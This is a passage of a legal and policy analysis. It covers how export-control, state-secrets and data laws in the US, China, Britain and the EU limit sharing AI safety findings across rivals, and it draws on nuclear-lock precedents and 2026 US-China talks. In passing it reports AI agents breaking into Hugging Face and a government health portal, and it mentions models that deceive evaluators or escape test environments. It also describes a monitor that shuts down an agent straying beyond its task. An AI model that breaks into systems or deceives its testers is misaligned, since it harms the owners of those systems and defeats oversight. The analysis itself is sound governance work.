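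Military AI falls under stricter rules. The law's Chinese text, *中华人民共和国出口管制法* (National People's Congress Standing Committee, 2020), defines military products to include technology and services for military purposes. It divides control between departments of the State Council (China's cabinet) and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Only companies with a state-granted right to export arms may sell military products abroad. A Chinese contractor with a failure analysis like the one in test case 5 would therefore be in much the same position as the American contractor.

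China's export control law has no general exclusion for published information or fundamental research like those in the US Export Administration Regulations, but the Commerce Ministry has written such exclusions into particular controls. When it restricted rare-earth technology in October 2025, it exempted technology in the public domain, basic scientific research and ordinary patent applications. But the same announcement listed teaching, joint research and consulting among the ways technology can be exported. The ministry suspended these controls a month later, but they show how it views research, and a Chinese scientist could probably assume safely that an openly published method is not controlled.

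### The technology catalogue

A separate set of rules covers commercially valuable technology with no military use. The Chinese State Council's regulations on importing and exporting technology, *中华人民共和国技术进出口管理条例* (2001), allow technology to move freely unless another law or regulation provides otherwise. They apply to transfers through trade, investment or "economic and technical cooperation", including technical services and the transfer of trade secrets. A joint safety project between two companies could count as such cooperation.

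The main exceptions are in a catalogue that the commerce and science ministries maintain. Nobody may export technologies in its prohibited part, and exporting those in its restricted part requires a licence. In August 2020 the ministries added several AI entries to the restricted part, including speech synthesis, voice-recognition interfaces and personalised content recommendation based on data analysis. The last entry gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok's algorithm. They also added "information countermeasures", which include techniques for finding software vulnerabilities and for writing and planting malicious code. The July 2025 revision mainly concerned battery materials and metal processing, and did not change the AI entries.

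A finding about language models in general fits none of these entries. A method for making a voice assistant ignore commands hidden in background noise might fit the entry on interfaces, and a report on how an AI agent found and exploited a flaw could easily fall under information countermeasures. The countermeasures entry has no exclusion for vulnerability reports like the American one.

In China, the exporter of a restricted technology applies to its provincial commerce department, which consults the science authorities. If they approve, the exporter receives a letter of intent, which it needs before it can begin substantive negotiations with the foreign party. It needs a second approval after signing the contract. A Chinese laboratory with a restricted technique could therefore break the rules by settling the terms of a joint project before applying.

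### Data and state secrets

Many safety findings consist of records, such as logs of conversations in which a chatbot misled its users. Article 36 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without approval from the "competent authority", which the article does not name. It doesn't mention scientific institutes, so a Chinese developer could send logs to a foreign university without triggering Article 36, but would need approval to send them to American investigators looking into an accident. The article probably doesn't apply to a government institute that only tests models, but it probably does apply to BIS, which has its own enforcement agents.

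Other Chinese rules apply regardless of who receives the data. A company must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before sending "important data" abroad, meaning data whose leak could harm national security or public safety. The regulator eased the rules in March 2024. Companies need not treat data as important unless officials have notified them or published a description of it, and data from academic cooperation can leave freely if it contains no important or personal data. A developer can also export non-sensitive personal data on fewer than 100,000 people a year without a filing, so it could usually share a modest set of logs after removing sensitive details.

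China's State Secrets Law covers defence, diplomacy, and science and technology, among other subjects. Officials classify information as secret, highly secret or top secret, normally for up to 10, 20 or 30 years. Unlike the American order, the law can cover information that the government does not own or control. A revision that took effect in May 2024 added a looser category of "work secrets", for matters that are not state secrets but whose disclosure would have adverse effects. A Chinese naval tester's findings on false alarms would almost certainly be secret, and a state-funded study of how to disable an opponent's models might be too.

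In China, an organisation that needs to give a state secret to a foreign partner must get approval from the responsible national or provincial department and sign a confidentiality agreement with the partner. Anyone who works with secrets needs permission to travel abroad, and restrictions on travel and employment continue for a time after they leave the job. The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, also protects other documents and data "related to national security and interests", even if no official has marked them secret. Scientists cannot easily tell what that category covers, and this uncertainty probably discourages them from discussing unpublished work with foreigners more than any licensing rule does.

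The table shows how these laws would probably apply to a Chinese organisation that wanted to share its findings with an American one.

| What the Chinese organisation wants to send | Law most likely to apply | Who can permit it |
|---|---|---|
| An unpublished report on an alignment method for models in general | None, unless officials see a danger to national security | Commerce Ministry |
| An unpublished method that protects a voice assistant from hidden commands | Technology catalogue | Provincial commerce department |
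| A few thousand chatbot logs without personal details | None, unless officials have designated the data as important | Cyberspace Administration |
| The same logs, for an American criminal investigation | Data Security Law, Article 36 | The unnamed "competent authority" |
| An analysis of why a targeting system failed | Export Control Law and State Secrets Law | Military export authorities and the department responsible for the secret |

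### How much Chinese laboratories share in practice

Chinese developers publish a great deal despite these laws. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, found that Chinese output of technical papers on the safety of advanced AI more than doubled in the year to May 2025, to roughly 26 a month. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of leading models for hacking ability, deception, self-replication and other dangers, and in September DeepSeek included safety tests in its *Nature* paper on the R1 model.

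Chinese developers also publish model weights on a large scale. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, calculated that Chinese developers accounted for about 17 percent of downloads of open models in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers. Foreign scientists can study these models' failures without asking anyone in China. Alibaba has released the weights of speech-synthesis models, although speech synthesis is in the export-control catalogue. Either officials do not regard open release as an export or they approved these releases privately.

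China's official policy favours sharing safety knowledge, at least in general terms. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the country's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, lists openness and cooperation as one of its five principles and includes preventing loss of control in another. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, describes itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). According to AI Safety in China, Concordia's newsletter, a report by the World Internet Conference, which has close ties to the Cyberspace Administration, proposed shared tools for safety evaluation and early warnings across borders.

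The security services are more cautious. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that people in China were causing large leaks by using foreign AI products for sensitive work and sending data abroad, according to etnet's *國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰* (2026). A Chinese researcher who entered a laboratory's unpublished results into an American model as part of a joint test would be doing something close to what he described.

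Limits on people may matter more than limits on documents. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. This was not a formal ban. Reports the next month said that some DeepSeek staff had to hand in their passports. In January 2026 China's Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that Chinese engineers founded and later moved to Singapore, complied with the rules on exporting technology. The case involved a sale, not safety research, but it showed that moving abroad does not necessarily free Chinese engineers' work from Beijing's control. Most of them can still publish papers easily, but it has become harder for them to spend a month in a foreign laboratory, where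 they could explain what the papers leave out.

### Liu Chong's proposal for shared terms

Liu Chong, who directs research on technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an institute linked to the Ministry of State Security, has suggested an exchange that these laws would hardly restrict. In an article of 28 September 2026, three days after the presidents' summit in Washington, he proposed that China and the United States first agree on what their terms for AI risk mean. According to *Quản lý rủi ro AI*, an article on the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới that relays a South China Morning Post report, he thinks officials, companies and researchers should be able to say when a model's autonomy becomes dangerous, when its behaviour counts as a security incident, and when developers should slow or stop training. Liu argued that neither side would have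 to share model parameters or core technology, or adopt the other's policy on AI development.

He also thought that AI changes too quickly for a fixed line between safe and unsafe to work. He preferred a system that tracks risks as they change and sets a response for each level of risk, so that cooperation could continue even if competition intensified. Eventually, he wanted mature safety tools to be widely available to other countries.

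The legal part of his argument is sound. A definition of "dangerous autonomy" does not help anyone build or run a model, so it is hard to see how it could be technology under the EAR or a dual-use item under Chinese law. Scholars have already done some of this work. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution exchanged 20 terms at a meeting in Munich in February 2025 and each defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, count 14 rounds of these talks since October 2019 and three glossary reports from each side.

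The two sides run into difficulty when they use the terms. Suppose both agree that a model is dangerously autonomous once it can copy itself to another computer and keep running there. If Washington wants to know whether a Chinese model has done so, it needs the test results, and perhaps the test itself. Export and secrecy laws may apply to such findings about a particular system. The agreed channel for AI incidents will face the same problem. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes the analyst Paul Triolo as saying that the channel's durability depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

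Liu's proposal is also uneven, because he wanted American companies to disclose more but does not appear to have asked the same of Chinese companies. He complained, fairly, that most leading American models are closed, which makes their risks hard for outsiders to judge. Foreigners can test open Chinese weights themselves, but they can learn little from weights about what went wrong in training or about incidents inside a company. The link between Liu's institute and the security ministry suggests that Beijing would tolerate an exchange of terms, though an article by one of the institute's scholars is not government policy.

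Li Yan, a colleague at the institute, would go somewhat further. In *中美AI博弈*, an essay for the Hong Kong site HK01, she suggested that the two countries notify each other of major AI incidents, rehearse responses to extreme risks and share good practice. China could describe its rules for algorithms and AI agents, and the United States could describe its experience of deploying advanced models safely. Most of that material, apart from the incident reports, is already public.

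### Britain and the European Union

An American laboratory might hope to share research with China through a British or European partner, or might find that the partner faces licensing requirements of its own. British and EU export controls are very similar because Britain kept the EU's dual-use rules when it left. National authorities, such as the Export Control Joint Unit in Britain and BAFA in Germany, grant the licences.

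Britain and the EU both exempt technology that is "in the public domain", meaning available without restrictions on sharing it, and basic scientific research, which they define as work to gain new knowledge that is "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". Unlike the American exclusion, which depends on whether researchers mean to publish, the basic research exemption depends on the purpose of the work. A study of why neural networks generalise would qualify. A method for stopping a model from deceiving its testers has a practical aim, so it might not qualify even if its inventors plan to publish it. They may still publish it whenever they like, which would exempt it by putting it in the public domain.

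Export controls seldom affect alignment research in Britain and the EU, because neither control list has an entry for alignment methods. Britain and the EU also have no general deemed-export rule. A researcher in Cambridge can explain a listed technology to a Chinese colleague in the same building without a licence, unless the researcher knows that the information is for weapons of mass destruction abroad. Emailing the same information to Beijing requires a licence.

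Controls on military use can cover research findings that are not on a control list. Britain extended its control to China in 2022, but the widest form applies only after the government tells the exporter that a particular item may be for the armed forces, police or security services. The EU's version applies to countries under an arms embargo. European leaders declared an embargo on China in 1989, but in a political statement rather than the kind of formal decision the regulation describes, so whether the EU control applies to China is open to argument.

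### What a British testing institute could pass on

Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests American models, sometimes before release. It may therefore hold evidence that Chinese developers would find useful, and it is part of a government that has its own relations with Beijing. For example, it might find that an American model hides failed tasks from its users, and that a certain test reliably exposes this.

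The institute may share anything it has published, including its Inspect testing platform. It could probably also share the unpublished test, if its own staff wrote the test and it works on any model. British export law would not normally require a licence, and an official who discloses information as part of their duties does not break the Official Secrets Act 1989. Ministers or senior officials would then decide, on policy grounds, whether to share it.

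Evidence about the particular model is harder to share. Developers usually give testers early access on confidential terms, so the institute would need the company's consent. Even from London, it would also need an American licence to send the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence any weights or unpublished technical documents that the company supplied. A report that British staff wrote themselves might not need a licence, because the EAR generally do not cover foreign-made technology bound for China if controlled American content makes up no more than 25 percent of its value. But if the report repeats the developer's confidential explanation of its training method, sharing it could still be a re-export.

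The United States would probably not prosecute an allied government body over a borderline case. But the company could stop giving the institute access, and American agencies could stop sharing intelligence with it. If the institute's evidence includes classified American information, the institute also needs American consent.

Staff who acted on their own would be in a far worse position, because Britain's National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to disclose a trade secret to a foreign power without authority, punishable by up to 14 years in prison. A developer's unpublished test results could well be a trade secret.

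Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, to protect companies' confidential information. The office may share such information with regulators outside the Union only under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. It could therefore describe a danger to a Chinese regulator in general terms, but could not hand over an American company's incident report without such an agreement between the Union and China.

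## Lawful routes for passing safety knowledge to a rival

Chinese law may determine whether an American sender gets anything in return, but the sender first needs a lawful way to share the finding. Publication is often the simplest, and classified findings can go through the foreign disclosure process. If a finding is neither classified nor fit to publish, the sender can apply for a licence, work through a government programme, or rely on one of the few exemptions that officials have written for particular activities.

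### Individual licences

BIS can license almost any transfer that the EAR restrict, even one to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The applicant describes the finding, names every recipient and explains how they will use it. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy can also review the application, and a 1995 executive order gives the government 90 days to decide it or refer it to the President. A licence normally lasts four years. BIS often adds conditions, such as a ban on showing the material to anyone the licence does not name.

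There is no public example of a licence to send a safety finding to a listed Chinese laboratory. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because the Export Control Reform Act keeps licence applications confidential. The best-known licences for AI technology in China cover chips. On 20 November 2026 Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip that China could buy with a licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The administration therefore licenses sales that add to China's computing power, while BIS applies a presumption of denial to licences for sending the academy a report on preventing deception. The comparison is imperfect, because that presumption comes from the academy's place on the Entity List, whatever the report contains. But officials can approve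 transfers to China when they see an American interest in them.

### The exception for government programmes

Licence Exception GOV covers exports by American agencies and some exports on their behalf. eCFR's *§ 740.11 Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* lets an agency send an item without a licence for its own official use, or to carry out a programme with a foreign government if the programme is "authorized by law" and the President has some other means of controlling it. This part is not limited to allies. In July 2026, eCFR's *§ 740.2 Restrictions on all License Exceptions* still allowed its use for advanced chips going to countries under an American arms embargo, including China. A separate part, for "cooperating governments", lets exporters supply foreign agencies directly, but only those of partner countries, Singapore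 and Taiwan.

If the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, set up a joint testing programme with a Chinese ministry and the programme had a basis in law, the centre could send the ministry test software that would otherwise need a licence. A private laboratory could send its own software only if the agreement with China were in force and the laboratory had both a contract with an American agency and written authorisation from the agency's head or a delegate, listing the items and the recipients. Even then, the laboratory could not send anything that the EAR control because of chemical or biological weapons, such as the most dangerous answers in test case 3.

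The exception does not override other laws, and an agency may not use it to pass on a company's material as a favour to the company. BIS can withdraw any licence exception without notice. The Entity List rules also bar licence exceptions for a listed organisation unless its entry allows them, so the centre could not add the Beijing Academy to its programme under this exception.

The same section contains a model for mutual inspection. The United States and China have both joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors visit chemical plants in member states. GOV lets staff at an American plant show and explain controlled technology to foreign inspectors without a licence, provided everyone strictly protects confidential business information. If the two countries agreed to inspect each other's AI data centres, BIS could write a similar provision for those inspections.

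It can be unclear whether a programme is "authorized by law". BIS has declared that NASA's standard type of agreement, the Space Act Agreement, meets this test. The text in force in June 2026 contained no such declaration for agreements about AI.

### The arms-export exemption for government transfers

The ITAR have their own exemption for the government, which the State Department rewrote in 2019 to clarify when a transfer needs no licence (Federal Register, 2019). Under *§ 126.4 Transfers by or for the United States Government* (eCFR), an agency may transfer a defence article or perform a defence service if a binding international agreement provides for it. It may also do so under certain arrangements, aid programmes and arms sales that Congress has authorised, or as part of the Pentagon's security cooperation. Security cooperation is defined to include building relationships that promote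 "specific United States security interests", which seems broad enough to cover accident prevention with a rival.

The exemption does not, however, authorise anything inconsistent with an American arms embargo, such as the statutory ban on arms sales to China. An agreement between the two defence ministries to discuss accidents would therefore not allow a Pentagon engineer to explain the inner workings of a drone's emergency stop to Chinese officers. Nor may an agency's contractor use the official-use part of the exemption to release technical data to anyone from a country on the State Department's list. Sharing such data with China would first require the President to lift the statutory ban for that purpose, and would then require an agreement with China or an authorised programme.

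Congress authorised such a programme in 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, by passing the Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act, informally named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The Pentagon used the money to give Russia armoured blankets, accident-resistant containers and equipment for making railway wagons safer, which helped protect nuclear warheads in transit without making them more powerful. At the time, Washington feared that Moscow would lose control of its weapons more than it feared an attack. No comparable consensus exists about Chinese military AI.

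### The exemption for reporting vulnerabilities

Two BIS rules show how officials can exempt a whole activity from licensing. The first arose from a mistake by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states, not including China, that coordinate their export controls. In December 2013 its members agreed to control tools for making and operating intrusion software because they wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. But they also controlled technology for developing intrusion software. A researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's program often has to explain how an attack on it would work, and that explanation could be controlled technology.

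In May 2015 BIS proposed American rules that would have required a licence for every destination except Canada. It received more than 250 comments, most of them hostile. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, because its engineers discussed flaws across borders by email, in bug-tracking systems and in person. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo that year, citing the difficulty of getting licences in countries that followed the arrangement.

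BIS did not adopt the proposal. The United States went back to the other members with a delegation that included security professionals, and in December 2017 the group agreed to exempt two activities from the technology controls. "Vulnerability disclosure" means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. "Cyber incident response" means giving necessary information about an incident to the people responsible for dealing with it. BIS added these exemptions to the EAR in an October 2021 rule. The rule took effect in March 2022, and BIS revised it that May.

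The rule also created Licence Exception ACE, which lets American companies send cybersecurity tools that are still controlled to most countries. It excludes Chinese government bodies. Private companies in China generally qualify only if the tools are for vulnerability disclosure or incident response, or if the company is one of a few favoured kinds of customer, such as a bank or insurer. Nobody may use the exception if they know or have reason to know that the recipient will use the tool to break into computers without permission.

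These exemptions matter for AI because agents can now cause such incidents themselves. If an American laboratory's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, the laboratory could tell the hospital's security staff which flaw the agent had used and how. The exemptions depend on the purpose and the recipient, so the laboratory could not send the same attack code to a university that only wanted to study it.

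An exemption from the Commerce Control List does not lift Entity List restrictions, but BIS made a separate exception to those for one company, the Chinese telecoms maker Huawei. When it listed Huawei in May 2019, BIS issued a temporary licence that let people tell the company about security flaws in its equipment. In August 2020 it made a limited version permanent, for security research critical to keeping existing networks working reliably. Huawei ran networks that American and allied customers used, so an unreported flaw could have hurt them. The entries for Zhipu and the Beijing Academy contain no similar exception.

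### The exemption for technical standards

Huawei's listing also led to the second rule. Engineers from competing companies write the standards that let phones and networks work together, and Huawei took part in most of the bodies that set them. After May 2019, many American companies did not know whether their engineers could speak at a meeting that Huawei attended. Some told their engineers to stay silent, which left Huawei with more influence over the standards.

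In June 2020 BIS allowed companies to release certain technology to Huawei and its listed affiliates without a licence in order to develop or revise a standard. In September 2022 it extended the permission to every organisation on the Entity List and to some software. In July 2024 it widened the permission again and defined the permitted work by activity rather than by the type of body hosting the meeting. The exemption now covers developing, adopting or applying a standard intended for publication. It is limited to EAR99 items, items subject only to the lightest list controls, and some encryption needed for standards.

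An alignment method is usually EAR99, so this exemption could help the laboratory in test case 2. If a standards group that included Zhipu were writing a public standard for testing whether AI agents deceive their operators, the laboratory's engineers could explain the relevant parts of their unpublished report to the group. A joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which has American and Chinese members, already writes AI standards.

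The engineers could share only what the standard needed. They could explain why a test must hide from the model that it is a test, but a side conversation about improving Zhipu's next model would need a licence. Standards tend to record what a field has already agreed on, so the exemption suits a mature test better than a new discovery. The work must also lead to a published standard, so the exemption does not help with findings that are too dangerous to publish.

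BIS said the standards rules were needed to keep American companies influential, and the vulnerability rule protected American customers as well as foreign ones. In both cases, companies could identify specific work that the controls were disrupting. Even so, the vulnerability exemption came more than eight years after the original control.

### Permissive action links

The closest precedent for sharing a safeguard with a rival comes from nuclear weapons. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents a weapon from working until someone enters a code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in NATO countries, partly because he feared that a local commander or an allied army might use one without permission. That December, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, discussed the devices in a public speech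 on arms restraint. American officials hoped that Moscow would adopt similar controls.

Secrecy law limited what the Americans could say. The Atomic Energy Act protected warhead designs, but the idea that a weapon should need a code revealed nothing about how to build the weapon. The first locks were essentially electromechanical combination switches, so, as Bucknall and colleagues note, their basic design was simple enough to explain safely. It is less clear how much Soviet engineers learned from the Americans and how much they would have worked out themselves.

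Designers buried later locks deep inside the warhead so that a thief could not bypass them, and some locks disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes. Explaining how to install one meant explaining parts of the warhead. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compares several American decisions about sharing nuclear safety technology. He argues that sharing depends on the technology as well as on a government's wish to help a rival. A simple device can pass between states with little contact, but a complex one requires engineers to work closely together, which gives each side more opportunities to learn secrets and so requires more trust.

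China's case supports this. The United States considered helping China with such locks in the 1990s, but the Clinton administration decided against it. David Sanger and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* in November 2007 that officials feared the technology would improve Chinese warheads and reveal how American ones worked. The two countries' nuclear laboratories did exchange methods for guarding and accounting for nuclear material, and they demonstrated them in Beijing in 1998. That programme ended amid accusations of Chinese espionage surrounding the Cox report.

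With Pakistan, the law was a greater obstacle. Sanger and Broad reported that the US government debated sharing warhead security technology after Pakistan's first nuclear tests in 1998 and again after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Nuclear scientists favoured sharing it, but State Department officials concluded that this would violate American law and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids helping states outside the five recognised nuclear powers to make nuclear weapons. The Bush administration instead spent almost $100 million on other help, such as helicopters, night-vision goggles and training for guards. Pakistani officials also worried that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that would let the United States disable their weapons.

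The treaty did not prevent sharing safety knowledge with China, one of the five recognised nuclear powers, so that decision was mainly a judgment about risk. Russia, also one of the five, received much more. In December 1994 the United States and Russia signed an agreement to exchange unclassified technical information about warhead safety and security, and both declassified some material to make the exchange useful.

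American scientists also found a way to help their French colleagues without handing over designs. In the 1970s they listened to the French describe their warheads and indicated whether the work was on the right track. Richard Ullman called this "negative guidance" in *Foreign Policy* in 1989. France was an ally, and the American government had approved the conversations. The engineers who reviewed the Intelsat 708 crash made similar comments to Chinese colleagues without approval, and their companies paid millions of dollars.

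A general AI safeguard, such as requiring a person to approve an agent's riskiest actions, is like the early lock. An official can explain it in a few sentences. A safeguard inside a targeting computer is like the later locks.

### Limits on American officials

Officials who negotiate with China face restrictions on top of the export and secrecy laws. The best known is the Wolf Amendment, which Congress first passed in 2011 and has renewed in annual spending laws. It forbids NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to spend money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies unless a later law authorises it. Either agency may still proceed if, after consulting the FBI, it certifies to Congress in advance that the activity carries no risk of transferring sensitive technology or data and will not knowingly involve officials responsible for human-rights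 abuses.

The first dispute over the amendment concerned official talks. In May 2011 the director of the White House science office, John Holdren, met Chinese officials during a regular bilateral dialogue in Washington. The Government Accountability Office concluded that his office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the events. The Justice Department disagreed, arguing that Congress could not use its control of funds to stop the President from choosing who conducts diplomacy for him, and no court settled the question.

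The amendment does not cover the Commerce, State or Treasury Departments, so Bessent can lead talks on AI, and Commerce's testing centre can advise him. The White House science office would need to certify its part in a joint project or rely on the Justice Department's argument. That argument would be much weaker if the office went beyond diplomacy and funded a joint experiment with a Chinese laboratory.

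The two countries also have a science and technology agreement, which President Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed in 1979. It lapsed in August 2024, and they renewed it that December for five years. It now covers only basic research between government agencies and excludes critical and emerging technologies, a category in which the US government includes AI. American agencies therefore cannot use it as the legal basis for joint work on alignment, although a study of the mathematics behind neural networks might qualify if officials regarded it as basic research.

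### The dialogue of 2026

The two governments agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials supported the talks, arguing that they would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities.

At their Washington summit in September, Presidents Trump and Xi turned this into a standing dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly the same except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI". Each side promises to "exchange views on risks and benefits", but neither text mentions exchanging tests, data or methods. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree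 to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

The analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He suggested an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country as a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would produce far more reports. Under either threshold, the existing exemption for incident response would allow a company to explain the technical cause to those repairing the damage.

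Bessent described a more ambitious exchange on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two sides expected to share "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology. This comes close to sharing safety findings, but he did not say whether "best practices" meant a description of when to test a model, the tests themselves, or something in between.

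The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the public accounts do not mention any exchange of testing methods. According to the Chinese state news agency's report, reproduced in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump named super intelligence, along with farm products and energy, as an area for more cooperation. They agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, not for AI specifically.

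On his return, Trump went further and told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. Bessent said that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but in the same interview he limited the agreement to "major" military operations. The agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

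These statements have little effect on export law. An oral understanding between presidents is unlikely to be the binding agreement that the ITAR exemption requires, and a promise to exchange views does not provide for transferring anything. The understanding might support using Licence Exception GOV, since the President has constitutional power to conduct diplomacy, but an agency that wanted to send controlled software would be wise to get a written agreement and BIS's opinion first. The talks give officials a lawful setting to explain things that need no licence, which is enough for most alignment methods.

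### Test case 7: a safeguard explained in official talks

In test case 7, an official in talks between the two governments explains a safeguard that keeps an AI system under its operators' control. Suppose the safeguard is a second program that watches an AI agent's commands and shuts the agent down if it tries to reach computers outside its task. The official works for the Commerce Department's testing centre, which developed the program for civilian models.

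The official may explain how the safeguard works, including unpublished details, if the safeguard is unclassified and the centre approves. Approval is required because federal employees may not release their agency's non-public information on their own initiative. No export licence is necessary because the explanation is EAR99 technology, Chinese ministries are not on the Entity List, and no controlled use is involved. The centre could also give the Chinese side the program's source code on the same terms, after checking that it contains no working attack code.

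The answer could depend on who is in the Chinese delegation. Governments often bring outside experts to technical talks, and the delegation might include a scientist from the Beijing Academy. As with the professor in test case 2, the centre needs a licence if the official knows that the scientist will take the unpublished details back to the academy. An officer from a military-intelligence body would create a similar problem. The centre should ask for the delegates' names and employers beforehand and, if necessary, get a licence or confine the talk to published material.

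The official would need more permission if the program belonged to a company. Government testers often learn how a developer's safeguards work, and the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. The penalty is up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. The company could consent to the disclosure or send its own engineer to explain the program, but the engineer would have to follow the same export rules as in test case 2.

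If the program controlled an armed drone, the official could say that the drone has such a safeguard and that a human must approve each attack. The official could also hand over the Pentagon's published directive on autonomous weapons, which sets out its policy on human judgment. Explaining how the program detects a fault, or which commands it blocks, would release technical data, and the arms embargo prevents the government from using its ITAR exemption for that. Advising Chinese officers on fitting a similar safeguard to their own drones would be a defence service. If the drone's safeguard were classified, the official would also need foreign disclosure approval.

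## Whether the rules should make room for alignment research

An American official may describe a civilian safeguard to a Chinese delegation without a licence, but a laboratory needs one to send the same unpublished explanation to Zhipu. Nobody in the United States may help a Chinese army unit fit the safeguard to a drone without approval, which the State Department would almost certainly refuse. An exemption for alignment research would lift some of these barriers. The argument for one has four premises, and it fails if any of them is false:

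1. A rival's unreliable military AI endangers the sender as well as the rival.
2. The rival lacks some useful findings because of the law, and not because of trade secrecy or politics.
3. Sharing those findings would reduce danger more than it would strengthen the rival.
4. Officials can write a rule that separates those findings from the rest.

### Whether a rival's unreliable AI endangers the sender

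AI failures already cross borders. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Both AI systems were American and civilian, so these incidents are stronger evidence of China's interest in the safety of American AI than of the American interest in the safety of Chinese AI. But a Chinese system with access to weapons or military networks could fail in similar ways and harm the United States.

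Many failures of a rival's weapons make the other side safer. American forces benefit if a Chinese missile misses or a drone fails to take off. The United States is in danger when a system acts when it should not, for example by firing without an order or reporting an attack that is not happening. It therefore benefits from helping a rival prevent unwanted actions, but mostly not from helping it improve performance, so an exemption for "reliability" in general would be too wide. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a targeting system that is better at telling tanks from tractors hits fewer tractors by mistake and also destroys more tanks.

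A sceptic could add that the sender can protect itself without sharing any technique, by asking the rival to keep AI away from the most dangerous decisions, as the two presidents agreed to do for nuclear weapons in 2024. That promise is worth having, but it does not cover the radar or intelligence software whose errors shape what a human commander believes before deciding. A commander who is fully in control may still fire because of a false alarm.

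### Whether the law is what holds findings back

American researchers probably know things that Chinese developers would find useful. In January 2025, RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* judged that the United States quite clearly led China in technical safety. A column in Jewish World Review cites a count by Concordia, a Beijing consultancy, which found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety evaluation results with any release over the past year. This shows a gap in practice but not necessarily in knowledge, since anyone can download a testing platform such as Inspect.

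It is harder to show that export law causes the gap. An American laboratory can send DeepSeek, unlike Zhipu, an unpublished report on deceptive models without a licence. If laboratories keep such reports from DeepSeek as well, they must have other reasons that an exemption would not remove, such as protecting a commercial advantage or avoiding a hostile letter from Congress.

Politics is a barrier too. According to The Straits Times, Trump said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate.

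Chinese developers may not want the findings that American researchers most want to share with them. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, argues that Chinese policymakers worry more about deepfakes of leaders, chatbots that say the wrong thing about Taiwan, and social unrest than about AI as a threat to humanity. Chinese companies also believe that AI is a long way from rapidly improving itself. There are signs of change, however. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express in *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that the latest framework from the standards committee TC260 covers models that deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. The framework is non-binding, but it suggests there is an audience in China for the report in test case 2.

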